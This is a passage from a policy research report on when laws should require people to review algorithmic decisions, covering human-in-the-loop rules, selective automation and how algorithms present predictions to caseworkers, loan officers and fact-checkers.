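California has had a similar rule for health insurers since January 2025. Under SB 1120, only a physician or another qualified clinician, not an algorithm, may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Another law that Newsom signed in 2026, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. AB 1979 could restrict much more than SB 1120, depending on what counts as replacing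 a professional's judgment.

### Rules that protect people in one direction

The laws on firing and insurance require human review only for decisions that go against the worker or patient. An employer needs a person to corroborate a decision to fire, but can let the system decide that a worker has done nothing wrong. An insurer needs a clinician to refuse a treatment, but not to approve one. A hotline with a similar rule would need a person to approve each investigation, but could close reports automatically.

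The effect depends on whether the caseworker is reluctant or eager to investigate. When the prediction is 90%, the reluctant caseworker causes as much harm as under full delegation, while a caseworker with a 30% cutoff approves every investigation and causes no harm. When the prediction is 10%, the caseworker with the 30% cutoff would start needless investigations if given the final say, but the agency can prevent this by closing those reports automatically.

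So the rule lowers accuracy, by the designer's standard, when reviewers are more reluctant than the designer to take the harsher action. Supporters of SB 947 might reply that the rule is meant to do this, because if employers fire people too readily, a hesitant reviewer corrects the employer's goal.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen came up earlier, thinks oversight rules can do harm even if they change no individual decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight they call for, and that the policies legitimize faulty or controversial tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

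In Xu's model, by contrast, the caseworker understands the algorithm perfectly but fails the agency because the two have different aims. Xu's solution is to let the agency act on some predictions directly. Green would probably reject that for a tool whose use he considered unjustified.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. The assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act partly resembles this proposal, because the deployer must describe its oversight and notify a regulator. But the deployer does not have to show that the oversight works or obtain democratic approval.

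The evidence since 2022 supports Green only in part. In the European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending, professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, which fits his argument well. The Colorado trial does not fit it, because people used the score to make better choices. An agency could have presented that trial as the evidence Green wants, but the trial required putting the tool into use, so his proposal would need to allow for pilots. Delaying a tool also does harm if people make worse decisions without it.

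Oversight might be easier to judge if people had to record their reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a rubber stamp easily satisfies a rule that requires only approval. In Virginia, he notes, judges' reasons for departing from the risk score were not available for audit, so the racial pattern in their decisions appeared only in a later statistical study. He proposes that people record, with each important choice, the condition that would have reversed it. A caseworker might write, "Closed because a doctor has already examined the child; otherwise I would have investigated." A supervisor could then check whether a doctor had seen the child, and whether the caseworker did investigate similar reports when no doctor had. Lumbroso presents his own examples as illustrations, and they do not test whether such records improve decisions.

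The law firm DLA Piper similarly advises organizations to record and analyze overrides. But organizations cannot always tell from the number of overrides whether people have different aims or are making mistakes, as the comparison of reluctant and overconfident caseworkers showed. Recording the reasons for overrides might help if people gave their real reasons.

### Reasons for a human role that accuracy leaves out

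Someone who loses a job or a benefit may want to challenge the decision, and a person has to hear the challenge. Under SB 947, a worker receives a written notice that names a contact and can ask for a description of the data the system used. This is a good reason to have people available after a decision, but not to have them make every decision. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. Parents may complain about a needless investigation, but a child in danger is unlikely to appeal the closing of a report.

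Another reason for a human role is that somebody should be answerable for a serious decision, but it is difficult to make the right person answerable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision. Blame also changes decisions, as it did for the fearful caseworker described earlier, who investigated every flagged report because closing one might have brought personal consequences. A law would reduce that pressure if it held the designer responsible for the system's design and the caseworker only for reviewing reports properly.

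The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy, so experiments on accuracy cannot refute it. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, connects human discretion with individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits and not as an instance of a general pattern. Someone who accepts this may want a person to consider their case even if an algorithm would be right more often. But the argument supports a stricter rule than most laws contain, because a person who approves a recommendation without reading the file has not considered the case. Such a rule may also harm other people if it makes decisions worse.

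People can also protect against faults and changed conditions, as caseworkers did when Allegheny County's program displayed wrong scores. Suppose a fault makes a prediction of 90% meaningless, so that only half of the affected reports warrant investigation. If the agency investigated all of these reports, it would be right on 50% of them. The reluctant caseworker, unaware of the fault, would still be right on 80%. On reports without the fault, the agency is right 90% of the time and the caseworker 80%. Giving the caseworker every report therefore increases overall accuracy only if the fault affects more than a quarter of the reports.

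Checking a sample of reports also offers some protection and takes less work than reading them all. When the algorithm works, the caseworker forms a reassuring impression of about 26 in every 100 reports with a prediction of 90%. If the fault affected all of these reports, the figure would be about 50. The agency would be very unlikely to miss that difference in a random sample of 100, and could then stop acting on the predictions. The monitoring duty in Article 26 allows for such a check. A sample would be less likely to reveal a fault that affected only a few families, and those families would have no protection if nobody read their reports.

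### Whose goal defines a good decision?

All the calculations so far treat a decision as good if it serves the designer's goal, except where they count the burden on families separately. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) examine who has the power to set that goal. Their example is an employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend training for job seekers. A "strategic decision-maker", such as a politician, chooses the algorithm to serve social aims, and a "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker, makes the final decision about each person.

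If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the politician has no control over which aims the service pursues. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that a politician who ignores overrides when choosing an algorithm can pick the wrong one, even if caseworkers may change only a small share of its recommendations. As a precaution, they suggest choosing the algorithm that gives the best result under the worst overrides caseworkers could make.

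In a small experiment, researchers used a standard dataset of 506 areas around Boston to train models to predict whether home values were above the median. They penalized the models if predictions varied with the share of Black residents or with property taxes. Many weightings of the two penalties led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. Someone who could override 1% of the decisions could therefore replace one set of social priorities with another.

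In a second test, caseworkers overrode individual predictions to match the true answers. This tended to undermine the fairness goals because the data reflected existing inequalities. A caseworker can be right about each person and still work against a goal for the whole population. The experiment is only a demonstration, and in one comparison the model that best followed the politician's priorities was right 45% of the time, worse than guessing by coin toss.

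Tschiatschek and colleagues assume that the strategic decision-maker should set long-term goals, but acknowledge that this is top-down. The arrangement is most convincing if the goals come from a democratic process, because a caseworker who disregards them is then overruling voters. If an agency or a software company chose the goals without much scrutiny, the caseworker's disagreement may be one of the few checks on them.

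However, giving staff the final say is an unreliable way to correct a bad goal, even though it helps in this example. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and each investigation places a burden of 0.4 on the family, which the agency has ignored. The agency investigates all 100 reports with a prediction of 60%, so its decisions are worth 60 for the correct ones minus 40 for the burden, or 20. If the legislature made the agency count the burden, its cutoff would rise to 70%. It would close all 100 reports, and its decisions would be worth 40. The reluctant caseworker gets 80 right and investigates 56, so those decisions are worth 57.6.

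About half of the caseworker's advantage over the original policy therefore comes from a better goal, and the legislature could get that half by changing the agency's goal directly. The rest comes from the caseworker's private information. Relying on staff for both the goal and the information works only if their aims happen to match the public's. A caseworker with a 30% cutoff would place even less weight on the burden to families than the agency does.

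### Which laws leave room to automate some cases?

| Rule | When a person must take part | What the organization may automate | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to overrule the system | Potentially most decisions | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Before anyone acts on a biometric match | Nothing that follows from a match, unless an exemption applies to the second confirmation | December 2027 |
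| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Decisions within the exceptions | May 2018 |
| Canada's directive | For every final decision at the upper two impact levels | Decisions at the lower two levels | April 2020 |
| California, SB 947 | Before an employer relies mainly on a system to discipline or fire someone | Decisions not to punish | July 2027 |
| California, SB 1120 | Before an insurer refuses, delays or changes care on medical grounds | Approvals | January 2025 |

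Canada's upper levels and the EU's two-person rule leave the least room for automation, because they require a person to be involved no matter how good the prediction is. Article 14 leaves the most, provided that regulators accept that a person can have the power to overrule the system without reviewing every case. Under the California laws on firing and insurance, an organization can automate decisions that favor the worker or patient, but it must involve a person in the others, even when that person doesn't improve the prediction.

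## Which cases should people decide, and which should be automated?

Where the law does not require a person to make every decision, an agency could use selective automation, acting automatically on some predictions and leaving the other cases to people. In Xu's model, choosing which cases to automate requires knowing the caseworker's cutoff and reliability. A real agency seldom knows either, but it can still divide cases well if it can measure how often people are right.

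### Measuring people at each prediction

The agency starts with past cases for which it has both a prediction and the right answer. It groups them by prediction and counts how often people who saw the prediction decided correctly in each group. It then works out how often they would have been right by following the algorithm. Following a 90% prediction means answering yes, which is right 90% of the time, and following a 20% prediction means answering no, which is right 80% of the time. The agency leaves cases to people in the groups where they did better than the algorithm would have, and automates the rest.

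Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky develop this method in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (revised August 2026). V(x) is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a prediction of x. The agency compares V(x) with the larger of x and 1 − x.

For the caseworker with the 70% cutoff, V is 80% at predictions of both 60% and 90%, so the agency should leave the reports at 60% to the caseworker and investigate all of those at 90%. The overconfident caseworker from the earlier comparison also has a V of 80% at both predictions, so the agency should divide the cases the same way. The agency needs to know why people make mistakes to retrain them or change their incentives, but not to decide who handles which cases.

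If people shared the agency's aims and followed Bayes' rule, automating their cases might save time but could not make the decisions more accurate.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people shown a prediction of 70% must be equally accurate whether the algorithm would give every case in the group 70%, or half of them 50% and the other half 90%. If this assumption holds, an agency can measure V once and use it to forecast the results of arrangements it has never tried.

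### Checking facts with GPT-4o

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and reporting more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

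In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people made 45,030 assessments with GPT-4o's probability always on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). But when GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than guessing. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

The second stage, in September 2024, tested the resulting forecasts. Another 2,000 people each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. Four appear below, and the fifth replaced exact probabilities with three coarse levels. In the arrangement with automation but no AI information, people knew only that 57% of the statements left to them were true.

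| Who decides | Do people see GPT-4o's probability? | Forecast from first stage | Second-stage accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, always | No | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, always | Yes | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| GPT-4o when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-4o when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
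| GPT-4o, always | – | – | 73.3% | None |

The time in the third and fourth rows is an average over all statements, including the automated ones. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's share of the accuracy from its probabilities.

A human-in-the-loop rule would allow only the first two arrangements. The better of them was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best arrangement with automation, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It was also one percentage point less accurate than GPT-4o alone, although the first stage found no such gap. People did better with GPT-4o's probabilities than without them, so the rule did not make decisions worse than people would have made alone.

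The best arrangement beat full automation by 1.6 points, so human judgment still helped. But once GPT-4o had handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In the radiology experiment, dividing the cases between radiologists and AI was also usually better than combining their opinions on the same case.

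The forecasts were within 1.6 points of the results for every arrangement. The largest miss was for people working without AI, who did better than forecast, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. The method's assumption does not allow for this.

### Wanting to be right was not enough

Xu's explanation doesn't fit this experiment. The participants earned more for correct answers and had no stake in whether a statement was true, so their aims could differ from the researchers' only in how much effort to put in. The main problem was their overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false.

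Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky modeled how participants combined the evidence. When evidence should have quadrupled the odds, participants multiplied them by about nine if it was their own information and by about three, which is much closer to correct, if it was a prediction from GPT-4o. The model estimates that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of GPT-4o would raise it by 0.1. This analysis was not planned in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

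The radiologists described earlier made a different mistake. They gave the algorithm far too little weight, but they did not overrate their own readings. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, an agency should not borrow another occupation's thresholds.

GPT-4o's probabilities also crowded out effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But spending less time had little effect on what they found out. Seeing the probabilities made people's own information about 0.1 points less accurate on average, and 2.7 points less accurate on statements that GPT-4o gave less than a 25% chance of being true.

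More complex arrangements would have improved accuracy only slightly. A statistical formula that made the best use of both GPT-4o's and each participant's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation. Setting different thresholds for stronger and weaker participants would have raised accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model

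GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment. The researchers later gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and used their first-stage estimate of V to calculate how people would do with the newer model.

| Model | AI decides everything | People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | Best division | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
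| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Requiring people to decide every case is slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. The same reversal appeared in the calculations from Xu's model, but here it happens without any conflict of aims.

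The best division still leaves some statements to people, but they now improve accuracy over full automation by only 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3 (both calculated before rounding). Most of the statements left to them are near the edge of the range where they beat the AI. Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139, which would take nearly two hours at roughly 45 seconds each and add about four right answers.

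The researchers ran no new experiment with people for these figures. The figures assume that a person who sees "80%" responds the same way whichever model produced it, though people may well defer more to a model with a better reputation. The benchmark's mistakes also matter more as models improve. When the researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label, so its true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

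### Using the time that automation frees

These comparisons leave out what people could do with the time automation saves. Suppose an agency has 300 reports and enough staff to review each one once. The prediction is 95% for 200 of them and 50% for the other 100, and caseworkers' impressions are right 80% of the time. On the reports at 95%, the caseworker with the 70% cutoff would investigate even after a reassuring impression, so automating those decisions changes none of them. The agency gets 190 of the 200 right and 80 of the 100, or 270 in all.

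But the agency now has 200 reviews to spare. If three caseworkers review each of the uncertain reports and the majority decides, they get about 90 of the 100 right instead of 80, provided their errors are independent. Colleagues who hear the same call will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) call this kind of allocation triage in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They tested it on photographs of the retina that doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. Individual doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%. When the algorithm graded some of the images and the doctors devoted all their gradings to the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%, lower than the algorithm achieved alone.

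That result came from reshuffling gradings that doctors had already made. The MASAI breast-screening trial has since tried a related idea with patients, although radiologists still read every mammogram.

To choose the images well, Raghu and colleagues had to predict the doctors' errors as well as the algorithm's. Doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm on only about 5% of images. The team trained one program to predict where doctors would disagree and another to predict where the algorithm would fail, then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. Ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also helped, but less. Ranking them by the true error rates, which no clinic could know in advance, helped much more. The researchers conclude that better triage might now help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

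The framework can also allow for the view that a machine's mistake is worse than a person's. An agency that considers it twice as bad should automate only where the algorithm's error rate is less than half the person's. If people are wrong 20% of the time, the prediction would have to be above 90% or below 10%. A heavier penalty would leave fewer cases to automate, but perhaps still some. In the best ranking of retinal images by suitability for automation, the algorithm made no errors on the top 44%, though it could still make errors on new images.

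### Building an algorithm for the cases it will receive

Bansal and colleagues point out that the most accurate algorithm may not be the best teammate. This also applies when people hand whole cases over to an algorithm, because the designer can tailor it to the cases it will receive.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who either decides a case herself or hands it to a machine without reviewing the result. In one of its illustrations, the machine is a shopping agent. The shopper knows what she needs, the agent knows the market, and the right answer is the highest price she should pay. The paper also has a small numerical example, to which this report adds shopping labels. There are four kinds of purchase and four states of the market, and every combination is equally likely.

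| Right answer | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The shopper sees only her row, and the agent sees only the column. The penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. An agent built to be as accurate as possible on its own gives the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. The shopper handles purchase C herself, because the answer is always 40, and hands over the other three.

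But the agent's answers for markets 1, 2 and 4 are too high, because its designer included purchase C, which the agent will never receive, in the averages. If the designer leaves it out, the answers become 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, which are much better for the purchases the agent does receive.

| Agent | Average penalty if the agent decides everything | Average penalty for shopper and agent together |
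|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on its own | 202 | 54.5 |
| Built for purchases A, B and D | 268 | 5.3 |

An accuracy mandate that tested the agents on all four purchases would select the first one, and the shopper's average penalty would be ten times as high. This happens even though the shopper and the agent have the same aims and she uses what she knows without error. Greenwood and colleagues can make the gap between the two designs as large as they like by making one of the right answers more extreme.

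A designer might reach the better agent by releasing a general one, retraining it on the cases people hand over, and repeating. One round is enough in this example. In others, the process settles on an inferior design because which cases people hand over depends on the current version. In simulations with many features, the process usually came close to the best design, though these covered only simple, additive problems. A company that wants people to use its agent as often as possible may also build a worse one, by making it just good enough at everything for people to hand over every case.

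The model assumes that people know, for each kind of case, whether they or the machine will do better. But the fact-checkers were overconfident, which suggests that many people would keep cases they should hand over. A designer would then have to build for the cases people actually hand over.

### When the people being judged supply the information

Some algorithms rely on what people report about themselves, such as those used for loan or insurance applications. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) models what happens when applicants answer strategically. In the model, an organization commits to an automatic rule for a share of cases and leaves the rest to a person, who interprets the answers freely. Applicants do not know whether the rule or the person will decide their case, and all of them want the most favorable treatment, whatever the truth about them.

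One of his examples is an auditor who scores banks from 0 to 1 and wants to give high scores only to banks with high standards. Under full automation, banks will answer truthfully only if both answers are equally good for them. If banks dislike risk, the auditor can arrange this by giving a low but certain score to banks that admit to low standards, and a gamble between 1 and 0 to banks that claim high standards. If 40% of banks have high standards, the best rule of this kind gives the auditor an average payoff of 0.67 when banks are truthful, compared with 0.60 for giving every bank a zero without asking.

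The weakness is that banks do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth, so they have no incentive to answer truthfully. If they answer at random, the auditor earns less than 0.58 and would have done better without asking them.

The chance of facing a person can remove this problem, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a rule scores half of the banks, giving 1 to any that answers "high" and 0 to any that answers "low". A person scores the other half after working out what each answer means. If the person also rewarded "high", every bank would say it. Banks will use both answers only if the person gives 1 for "low" and 0 for "high", and those scores make sense only if the good banks say "low" and the bad ones say "high". The answers are then reversed, but they still show exactly which banks are good.

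In that example, the rule gets all of its cases wrong. This loss of accuracy shrinks as automation spreads, because the rule has to offset a smaller chance that a person will decide the case. When 99% of cases are automated, the rule's average scores for the two answers need to differ by only about 0.01, and the organization can otherwise design the rule to make good use of the information in the answers.

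Iakovlev proves, under some technical conditions, that full automation never gives an organization the best guaranteed result. The organization can automate a share of cases as close to 100% as it likes, but people must decide the rest. Leaving every case to people guarantees nothing either, because applicants can again give uninformative answers. The result therefore supports keeping some human decisions, but not requiring people to make all of them.

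The guaranteed benefit may be small. In a numerical example, an insurer's payoff is about 0.21 without any information from applicants and 0.23 with the best mix of automatic and human decisions. Full automation could earn 0.27, but only if applicants cooperated. The guarantee also assumes that applicants don't all give the same answer. The paper is purely theoretical, and real applicants seem unlikely to arrive at upside-down answers by themselves. The argument is weaker where the algorithm relies on records that the people being judged cannot influence, as the child-welfare scores mostly do.

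### Keeping the division up to date

Selective automation works only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the cases given a 90% prediction turn out as predicted. If only 75% do, the agency will automate cases that should have gone to a caseworker who is right 80% of the time. Raghu and colleagues note that the raw scores from neural networks are often badly calibrated. For the fact-checking experiment, the researchers sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

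An agency can do the same only if it learns the right answers. A hotline does not learn the right answers for the reports it closes, so it may be unable to check its predictions or measure V. Fact-checking and retinal grading are convenient to study partly because researchers can establish the truth for every case.

The agency also needs legal authority to automate. Where the law requires a person to decide, the best arrangement in the fact-checking experiment was to show people GPT-4o's probability for every statement. This closed more than half of the accuracy gap between people working without AI and the best division of work between people and AI.

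Staff may lose skills if they stop seeing routine cases, and new staff may never develop those skills. The fact-checking experiment could not detect this because the typical first-stage participant finished in 44 minutes. If skills fade, V will fall over time, and an agency using old figures will keep assigning people cases that they no longer decide better than the algorithm.

A new model also requires new calculations. In theory, the range of predictions at which people do better stays the same, because V describes the people, not the model, and a better model puts fewer cases in that range. But people's responses may change too. Even with the same task and model, people's accuracy when shown GPT-4o's probabilities was 1.2 points lower in September 2024 than in July.

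An agency could watch for such changes by continuing to send people a random sample of the cases it would otherwise automate. If people get 80% of those cases right and the algorithm gets 90%, sending people 2% of them lowers accuracy across all of them by only 0.2 percentage points. The agency could avoid that loss by recording people's decisions without acting on them, though people may look less carefully at a case when their answer doesn't count.

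## Should an algorithm hold information back from the person who decides?

If the law requires a person to make every decision, an agency can't automate the cases that people decide badly, but it can still choose what information to show the decision-maker. Xu's softened predictions are a way of using that choice to get around a conflict between the agency's aims and the decision-maker's. Holding information back might also help when the decision-maker shares the agency's aims but misreads the evidence.

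### Grouping weak scores with strong ones

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose dividing an algorithm's scores into a few bands and telling the person only which band a case falls in. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve every applicant who is more likely than not to repay. Some applications leave her with a poor impression. Her impression adds no information, because the score already reflects everything in the application, but she treats it as new evidence and halves the odds of repayment. Half of these applicants have a score of 60% and the other half 90%.

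If she sees the exact scores, she lowers 60% to 43% and rejects those applicants, but she lowers 90% only to 82% and approves the others. If she learns only that a score is above 50%, she starts from the average of 75%, lowers it to 60%, and approves everyone. She then gets 60 of every 100 applicants with a score of 60% right, instead of 40, and her decisions on the stronger applicants stay the same.

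By Blackwell's theorem, the coarser message can't help someone who weighs the evidence correctly. It helps this officer because the strong scores raise the average enough to outweigh her mistake.

The benefit depends on where the designer puts the threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the score at which someone relying on the algorithm alone would switch from one action to the other. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that score is 50%. If a bad loan loses three times as much as a good one earns, the score is 75%.

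They prove that this threshold is close to the best one for a two-way message under two conditions. First, moving the threshold slightly must have little effect on how often people follow the message. Second, among cases right at the threshold, those where people follow the message must be about as risky as those where they don't. The second condition always holds when people know nothing that the algorithm doesn't. It could fail if, for example, people ignored the message mainly when they had good evidence against it that the algorithm lacked.

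### An experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea in autumn 2024 on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records showed which applicants had repaid on time. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision. After a practice round, each specialist judged 10 applications under each of five arrangements, in random order.

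| What specialists saw besides the application | Share right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The message with the 50% threshold improved accuracy by four percentage points over exact probabilities (95% confidence interval roughly one to seven points). Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced the gain to about three points. Specialists also decided about 7% faster. The other two thresholds did no better than exact probabilities, so simplifying the message was not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

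The specialists did worse with exact probabilities because they gave their own reading of the application too much weight, not because they had conflicting aims. Most of them approved applicants they rated as more than 50% likely to repay and rejected those they rated below 50%, as the bonus encouraged them to. The two-way message helped mainly by leading them to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have rejected.

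However, following the algorithm on every application would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists had no information that the algorithm lacked, so they could improve only by deferring to it more. A lender that is allowed to automate these decisions would do better by automating them than by redesigning the message. The experiment supports coarsening the message only where a person has to decide, and it doesn't show what would happen if that person had useful private information.

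### Why fact-checkers did as well with exact probabilities

Unlike the loan specialists, participants in the fact-checking experiment had information the AI lacked, because only they could search the web. In one arrangement, GPT-4o's probabilities were grouped into three bands, and participants saw only the band's average, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. They were right 72.5% of the time with these averages and 72.3% with exact probabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

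*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* explains this result using V, the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a given probability. V was about 73% at a probability of 24%, 64% at 57%, and 79% at 81%. If the designer had merged equal numbers of statements from the lowest and highest bands, people would have seen a probability of about 52% and been right only about 63% of the time, compared with 76% when the bands are kept apart. Because V curves upward, merging different predictions generally lowers accuracy. Within each of the three bands, though, V is almost a straight line, so replacing exact probabilities with their average loses very little accuracy.

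For Xu's caseworker, V jumps at the point where they become willing to act on a worrying impression, and merging predictions around such a jump can help. The fact-checkers' V had no such jump. They relied too little on GPT-4o's confident predictions, but they were still right more often when its predictions were confident than when they were uncertain, so hiding its confidence would have deprived them of useful information.

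The best message also depends on the designer's goal. The researchers calculate that a two-way message would have been best for the fact-checkers as well if the designer had wanted them to follow GPT-4o as often as possible. Following the algorithm was the best way to be right in the loan experiment, but not in fact-checking, because people often did better than GPT-4o when it was unsure. The three-level message showed them when GPT-4o was unsure, which a two-way message would have hidden.

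The two experiments also rest on different assumptions. The fact-checking method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption fails when the person and the algorithm rely on much of the same evidence, as they did in the loan experiment and probably do in child welfare and pretrial decisions. The overlap was small among the fact-checkers, since the correlation between their unaided judgments and GPT-4o's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

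The presentation also differed. Fact-checkers always saw a number, while loan specialists saw a message beginning with "Yes" or "No", which may have read like a recommendation. This wording can't explain the whole gain, because the messages with thresholds of 30% and 70% also began with "Yes" or "No". It may explain part of it, though, because "Yes" matched the better decision only when the threshold was 50%. Since the experiments differ in all these ways and in who took part, they can't show which difference matters most. An agency would need to test both formats on its own staff.

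### Recommending only where it changes decisions for the better

An algorithm can also withhold its recommendation in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, study a company whose algorithm can advise a manager to hire an applicant, advise against it, or give no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation can move the manager only toward the recommended choice. It therefore changes the decision only if the manager would otherwise have chosen differently and is willing to follow it. The algorithm should make a recommendation where these changes correct more mistakes than they cause.

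Suppose a manager correctly judges 90% of applicants for familiar jobs and 55% of applicants for unfamiliar ones. An algorithm correctly judges 70% of applicants for the familiar jobs and 75% for the unfamiliar ones. The manager follows half of the algorithm's recommendations, whether or not they are right, and otherwise relies on her own judgment.

| | Right out of 60 for familiar jobs | Right out of 40 for unfamiliar jobs | Total right out of 100 |
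|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 42 | 30 | 72 |
| Manager alone | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Manager with a recommendation on everyone | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| Manager with recommendations for unfamiliar jobs only | 54 | 26 | 80 |

The manager decides worse with a recommendation about every person than she would alone. When the algorithm makes only selected recommendations, she decides better than either she or the algorithm would alone. In McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier model, the algorithm avoided borderline recommendations because people feared blame for defying them. This manager has no such fear, but the algorithm still holds some recommendations back because she can't tell which ones deserve her attention.

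McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They randomly assigned participants to algorithms built on different assumptions about when people follow advice. Participants did best with an algorithm designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. They outperformed both unaided participants and every algorithm alone. This kind of complementarity has not appeared in many experiments, although a simulated hiring task leaves out much of what a real manager would know and want.

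To build such an algorithm, a company needs to know where its managers make mistakes and which applicants turn out to be good. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to do this using only records of unaided decisions, by assuming that people are more likely to follow a recommendation on the cases they handle badly. That assumption would fail for an overconfident manager who makes her worst decisions when she feels most certain. The records may also go out of date once everyone has the tool, because the company no longer sees what its managers would do without it.

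Managers can also read meaning into a missing recommendation. This does little harm if they learn that the algorithm makes no recommendations about applicants for familiar jobs. But if it withheld recommendations mainly for weak applicants, managers might start to treat a missing recommendation as advice to reject. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this by letting the effect of each recommendation depend on the whole rule that produces it, which also makes the best rule harder to find.

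### Does the person ask why they are seeing this?

An algorithm could instead show a few facts from a long file and leave the conclusion to the person. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares two kinds of reader. A "sophisticated" reader considers why the algorithm chose these facts and draws conclusions from the choice. A "naive" reader takes the facts at face value and fills in the rest with a best guess.

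Suppose a file contains two facts, a parent's criminal record and a child's school attendance. Each is worrying in half of all families, independently of the other, and a report warrants investigation only if both are worrying. The caseworker has time to read only one fact and investigates if the probability that the report warrants it is at least 40%.

Under one rule, the algorithm shows the criminal record when both facts are worrying and the attendance otherwise. A sophisticated caseworker gets every report right by noticing which fact appears. A naive one gets a quarter of them wrong, because when the attendance is worrying and the criminal record is clean, they see only the bad attendance, guess a 50% chance that the record is bad too, and investigate needlessly.

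A simpler rule shows a reassuring fact if the file contains one, and otherwise shows one of the two worrying facts. With this rule, both caseworkers get every report right. A caseworker who sees a reassuring fact knows that the report doesn't warrant investigation, and one who sees a worrying fact puts the probability at 50% or more and investigates.

Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and that finding the best such rule can take an impractical amount of computation. A rule designed for naive readers is much easier to compute, and sophisticated readers do at least as well with it as naive readers do, though they may do far better with a rule designed for them. An agency that doesn't know how its staff read a screen would probably be wiser to design for naive readers.

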